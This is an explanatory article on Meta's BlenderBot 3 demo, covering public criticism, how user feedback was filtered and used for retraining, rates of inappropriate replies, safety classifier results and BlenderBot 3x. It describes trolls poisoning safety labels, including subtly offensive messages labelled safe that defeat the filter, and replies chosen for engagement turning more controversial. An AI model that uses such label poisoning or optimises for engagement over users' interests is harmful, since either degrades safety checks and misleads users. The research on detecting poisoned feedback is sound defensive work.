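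Meta regarded the demo as part of that research, and Horwitz came to a similar view. Early in the thread, Horwitz called it irresponsible to train models on the open internet and users' queries, and mocked the idea that Meta would build the chatbot while outsiders found its faults. By the end, Horwitz regretted the word "irresponsible" and welcomed the chance to see how such a model worked "before someone tries to build a product". Horwitz wrote that it would have been irresponsible if Meta had used the model for anything more than a demo.

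Meyer also thought Meta's research case was fair, but criticised the restriction of the demo to the United States. The restriction probably spared Meta trouble with countries such as Germany, where Holocaust denial is illegal, but feedback from Americans alone could give later products an American bias.

Vice questioned whether more data would help, arguing that there was no clear way to tell helpful feedback from bad-faith feedback. Meta's researchers had partly addressed this problem in a test where half the simulated users were malicious. Judging users by their behaviour across many messages helped cut a model's error rate from 31% to 12%. That was still three times the 4% achieved with only helpful users, and real users could be harder to tell apart.

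Others objected to how the chatbot avoided offensive topics. A Cambridge University researcher, writing in The Conversation, tested it with racist statements and found that it changed the subject without challenging them. The researcher and a student had built a system called AutoCounterspeech, which answered such statements with facts or corrections, and argued that silence could reinforce prejudice.

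The Nieman Lab transcript shows both kinds of failure in one conversation. When the journalist Joshua Benton claimed that the 2020 election was stolen, the chatbot asked about hobbies. It also changed the subject when he called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Meta had warned in its launch post that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic, and it accepted duller conversations for the sake of safety. But the chatbot still agreed that Alex Jones, the broadcaster and conspiracy theorist who had spread the Sandy Hook hoax claim, seemed "pretty cool".

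## What the collected feedback showed and changed

Meta had opened the demo to get conversations and feedback that it could not get from paid workers. In 2023 Xu led the paper that tested how useful this data was. The public's conversations were very useful for retraining the chatbot, but the public's ratings added much less.

### From a click to a new model

Clicking thumbs-down did not change the model during a conversation. Xu and colleagues used the data later, in stages:

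1. A user rated a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and, if it was bad, chose a reason such as "off topic". The user could also add a comment.
2. The researchers removed identifying details and gave a sample of messages to crowdworkers. Three workers judged whether each message was good or bad, and why.
3. The researchers trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good. It learned from the crowdworkers' labels, the public's ratings and older safety datasets.
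4. The reward model labelled the many replies that nobody had rated.
5. The researchers retrained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones. For the bad ones they used the Cringe loss, a method that Xu had helped to develop. At each word of a bad reply, it makes that word less likely compared with another that the model might have used.
6. The retrained chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model labelled those too, and the training began again.

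BlenderBot 3x did not learn from the users' written comments.

### Which feedback helps most

Before the launch, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in a companion paper, using the paid workers' corrections. They retrained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters each: BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, a search-based model whose modular design BlenderBot 3 inherited. Workers then talked to each version and rated its replies.

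| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad ratings, using Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to steps plus ratings, using Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

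Correcting a search query or picking out the right passage helped more than any other single kind of feedback, but it is a lot to ask of someone chatting for fun. Xu and colleagues warned that such requests could put the public off, and thought quick ratings or natural comments might suit a public demo better.

### Filtering out malicious users

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who give false ratings on purpose, because it is hard to know which labels from real users are false. They divided 200 messages, already labelled safe or unsafe, among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Half of these users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

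A safety classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The researchers looked for false labels by training classifiers on part of the data and comparing their predictions with the labels in the rest. Removing each message where the prediction and label disagreed cut the error rate to 19%. The best method also removed every message from users with too many disagreements, which cut it to 12%. Removing exactly the false labels would have given 8%, still above 4% because it leaves less training data.

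The method failed against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. With those users, the error rate was 28%, higher than the 21% without filtering.

On the demo's data, a similar filter only slightly improved a reward model trained on the public's ratings, raising its agreement with crowdworkers from 80.7% to 82.0%. This may be because hostile users often rated replies honestly. Even in hostile conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those that users had not rated.

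### What the public's ratings were worth

Crowdworkers often disagreed with the public's complaints. They rated as good 45.8% of the replies flagged as inappropriate and 53.2% of those flagged as nonsensical.

In the 2023 paper, Xu and colleagues also varied the number of paid labels used to train the reward model. With 1,931 paid labels and no public ratings, its accuracy was 82.5%, slightly better than with about 80,000 public ratings and no paid labels. With 19,312 paid labels, adding the public's ratings raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%. Anyone who could afford that many paid labels therefore had little need for the public's ratings, although the test favours paid labels because crowdworkers also supplied the answers that counted as correct.

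However, the paid workers were labelling the public's conversations, which were harder to replace. Adding existing dialogue datasets to the training of the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 did not improve it. The reward model rated 82.9% of its replies as good, compared with 83.3% before. Adding the demo's replies, sorted into good and bad, raised the figure to 90.4%. This measure was not fully independent, because the reward model had also sorted the replies, but a separate comparison with replies written by researchers also showed a gain. This is good evidence for Meta's argument that paid workers' conversations are a poor substitute for the public's.

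### How many replies were inappropriate?

Users flagged about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, both in Pineau's early figures and in the data up to 17 November 2022. Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages, nearly half of them from the chatbot, and found 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues also classed a conversation as "adversarial" if the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as "standard" otherwise. This test is rough because a single false alarm was enough to class a conversation of fewer than 20 messages as adversarial.

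The table applies each rate to the 260,000 messages in Pineau's statement. The last two rows show what the total would be if every conversation were of that kind.

| Measure | Rate | Messages out of 260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' flags, first days | 0.11% | 286 |
| Crowdworkers, all conversations | 1.1% | 2,860 |
| Crowdworkers, standard conversations | 0.59% | 1,534 |
| Crowdworkers, adversarial conversations | 2.4% | 6,240 |

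The last rate is 2.2% in the paper's text but 2.4% in its table. About 29% of the chatbot's messages were in adversarial conversations, so those conversations would account for roughly 1,800 of the 2,860.

If crowdworkers had judged the 286 flagged messages as they judged later ones, they would have called only about 155 of them bad. Users would then have flagged at most one in 18 inappropriate replies.

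Users missed so many mainly because only 31% of them gave any feedback. Those who did rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the BlenderBot 3 interface and then interviewed them. The participants said they were willing to give feedback, but rating a message meant interrupting the conversation. One explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." A more engaging chatbot may therefore get fewer complaints because users don't want to stop and rate its messages, even if the messages are no better.

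Users flagged 0.104% of replies in adversarial conversations and 0.099% in standard ones, although crowdworkers found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial group. Users who were trying to provoke the chatbot had even less reason than others to flag an inappropriate reply, since that was what they wanted.

The crowdworkers' figures don't show how often the chatbot gave replies like those reported in the press. Xu and colleagues have no separate count of antisemitic remarks or false claims about elections, though some of the false claims may be among the 6.0% of the chatbot's messages that crowdworkers labelled "nonsensical".

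The users behaved much worse than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of their messages inappropriate, and 23.0% in adversarial conversations.

### A quieter trial before the launch

Before the launch, Meta tested the demo with a small group recruited through advertisements. According to Xu and colleagues, these people were much less hostile than later users, set off the safety classifier less often and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. The researchers think that news coverage, social media posts and the website's design affected how people behaved after the launch.

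They give no figures for this comparison, and other pre-launch data doesn't fit it well. In the sample of real conversations used by Ju and colleagues, about 13% of users' messages were rude or inappropriate, which is no lower than the 10.3% after the launch. But that sample was small and may have come from a different trial.

If the trial really was so much quieter, the low complaint rate before the launch was a poor guide to what would happen once reporters and their readers started using the chatbot.

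### The retrained safety classifier

The crowdworkers' labels were also used to build a new version of the safety classifier that checked messages in the demo. The new version had an F1 score of 98.44 on the demo's data, compared with 51.42 for the old one.

The comparison is unfair to the old classifier, which had been running during the demo, so any offensive reply that reached a user was one it had already missed. The new classifier also had the advantage of training on data from the same source. It was better suited to the demo but no better at recognising offensive language in general. On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset the two were practically equal, at 80.48 and 80.49. On another set of messages, which workers had written to fool a classifier, the score fell from 86.21 with the old classifier to 78.71 with the new one, although Xu and colleagues describe the results on the older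 datasets as similar.

### A second attempt at baked-in safety

Xu and colleagues also returned to baked-in safety, which the team had decided not to use in BlenderBot 3. The earlier version of the method had changed the subject at random. This time, they replaced unsafe replies in the training data with messages that named the topic, called it sensitive and suggested talking about something else. They also used these messages as examples of bad replies in safe conversations, so that the model would learn when not to use them.

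They tested the method on the 3-billion-parameter model. The reward model scored the general quality of the replies, and the new safety classifier checked whether they were safe.

| Version | Good replies | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Retrained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
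| The same, plus one fixed safe message | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied safe messages | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied messages, discouraged in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

When the model had a single fixed message, it used that message far too often. Varying the message mostly solved this, and teaching the model when not to use it brought the quality score back to 90.4%.

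The safety figures are less convincing. The classifier that scored the replies had also selected the unsafe training examples, so the model may have learned to avoid whatever that classifier could detect. Any offensive replies the classifier missed would count as safe. Xu's team had used human judges in 2020 but not here. The improvement in hostile conversations is probably real, given its size, but 99.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often people would find the replies acceptable.

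### BlenderBot 3x

For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the researchers started again from OPT-175B and trained it in three rounds with the Cringe loss. Both the reward model and the new safety classifier labelled the replies. To guard against trolls, they discarded replies labelled good if the user had written anything unsafe in the conversation. The researchers' account of this training does not mention baked-in safety messages.

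Crowdworkers compared the old and new models on 213 conversations from the demo, all with safe contexts.

| Crowdworkers' judgement | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% |

The share of good replies rose with each round of training. The fall in inappropriate replies is harder to assess, because such replies were rare and the paper reports neither the number of replies judged nor a significance test.

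Members of the public also tried the new model, BlenderBot 3x, in the demo. Across 957 conversations with either BlenderBot 3x or BlenderBot 3, they liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, compared with 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They flagged fewer of BlenderBot 3x's replies as inappropriate (0.07% compared with 0.15%) but more as nonsensical (0.52% compared with 0.38%).

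Xu and colleagues write that BlenderBot 3x is safer "in challenging situations", but they report no test of the full-size model with hostile users in the main text or the appendix. The results that support the claim come from the small model with baked-in safety. The small model trained more like BlenderBot 3x, without baked-in safety, gave slightly fewer safe replies than the original in the most hostile conversations. The larger model may have done better, since the safety classifier also helped to label its training data, but no published result confirms this.

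### The released conversations

Meta kept its promise to publish data from the demo. With the 2023 paper, Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 conversations, containing about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They also released the crowdworkers' labels for about 23,000 messages. Meta had also promised updated model snapshots, but the new releases listed in the paper do not include the weights of BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues do not say when or why the demo closed.

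In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used the conversations to test whether a chatbot could improve without ratings. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would respond to a reply, write a long message or sound happy. The 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies, and a classifier picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

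Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made the chatbot's replies more controversial and less friendly. An OpenAI model, whose labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, classified 24.5% of these replies as controversial, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary chatbot. Unfriendly replies rose from 9.0% to 12.5%, and people did not prefer the new replies overall. Choosing replies likely to get a happy answer cut the controversial share to 8.5%, half that of the ordinary chatbot, and people preferred these replies to the originals.

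### Learning from what users write

More recent research has looked for feedback in users' ordinary messages instead of asking them to click. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, on which Xu was joint second author, examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model sorted the users' messages and classed 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. BlenderBot's users had rated only about 4.5% of its replies, though people also use ChatGPT for different purposes.

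The researchers had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions. Without quality filtering, the training added only 2.5 points to the model's score on a test of how well it served individual users. The gain was 23.4 points when a reward model first removed poor rewrites. Feedback from the public still needed careful sorting, as it had with BlenderBot.

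*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way of learning from such conversations, with no ratings or other explicit feedback. Training on WildChat and a related dataset made models better at following instructions without making them worse at mathematics, coding or other tasks. In simulations, the models also adapted to individual users' preferences over time.
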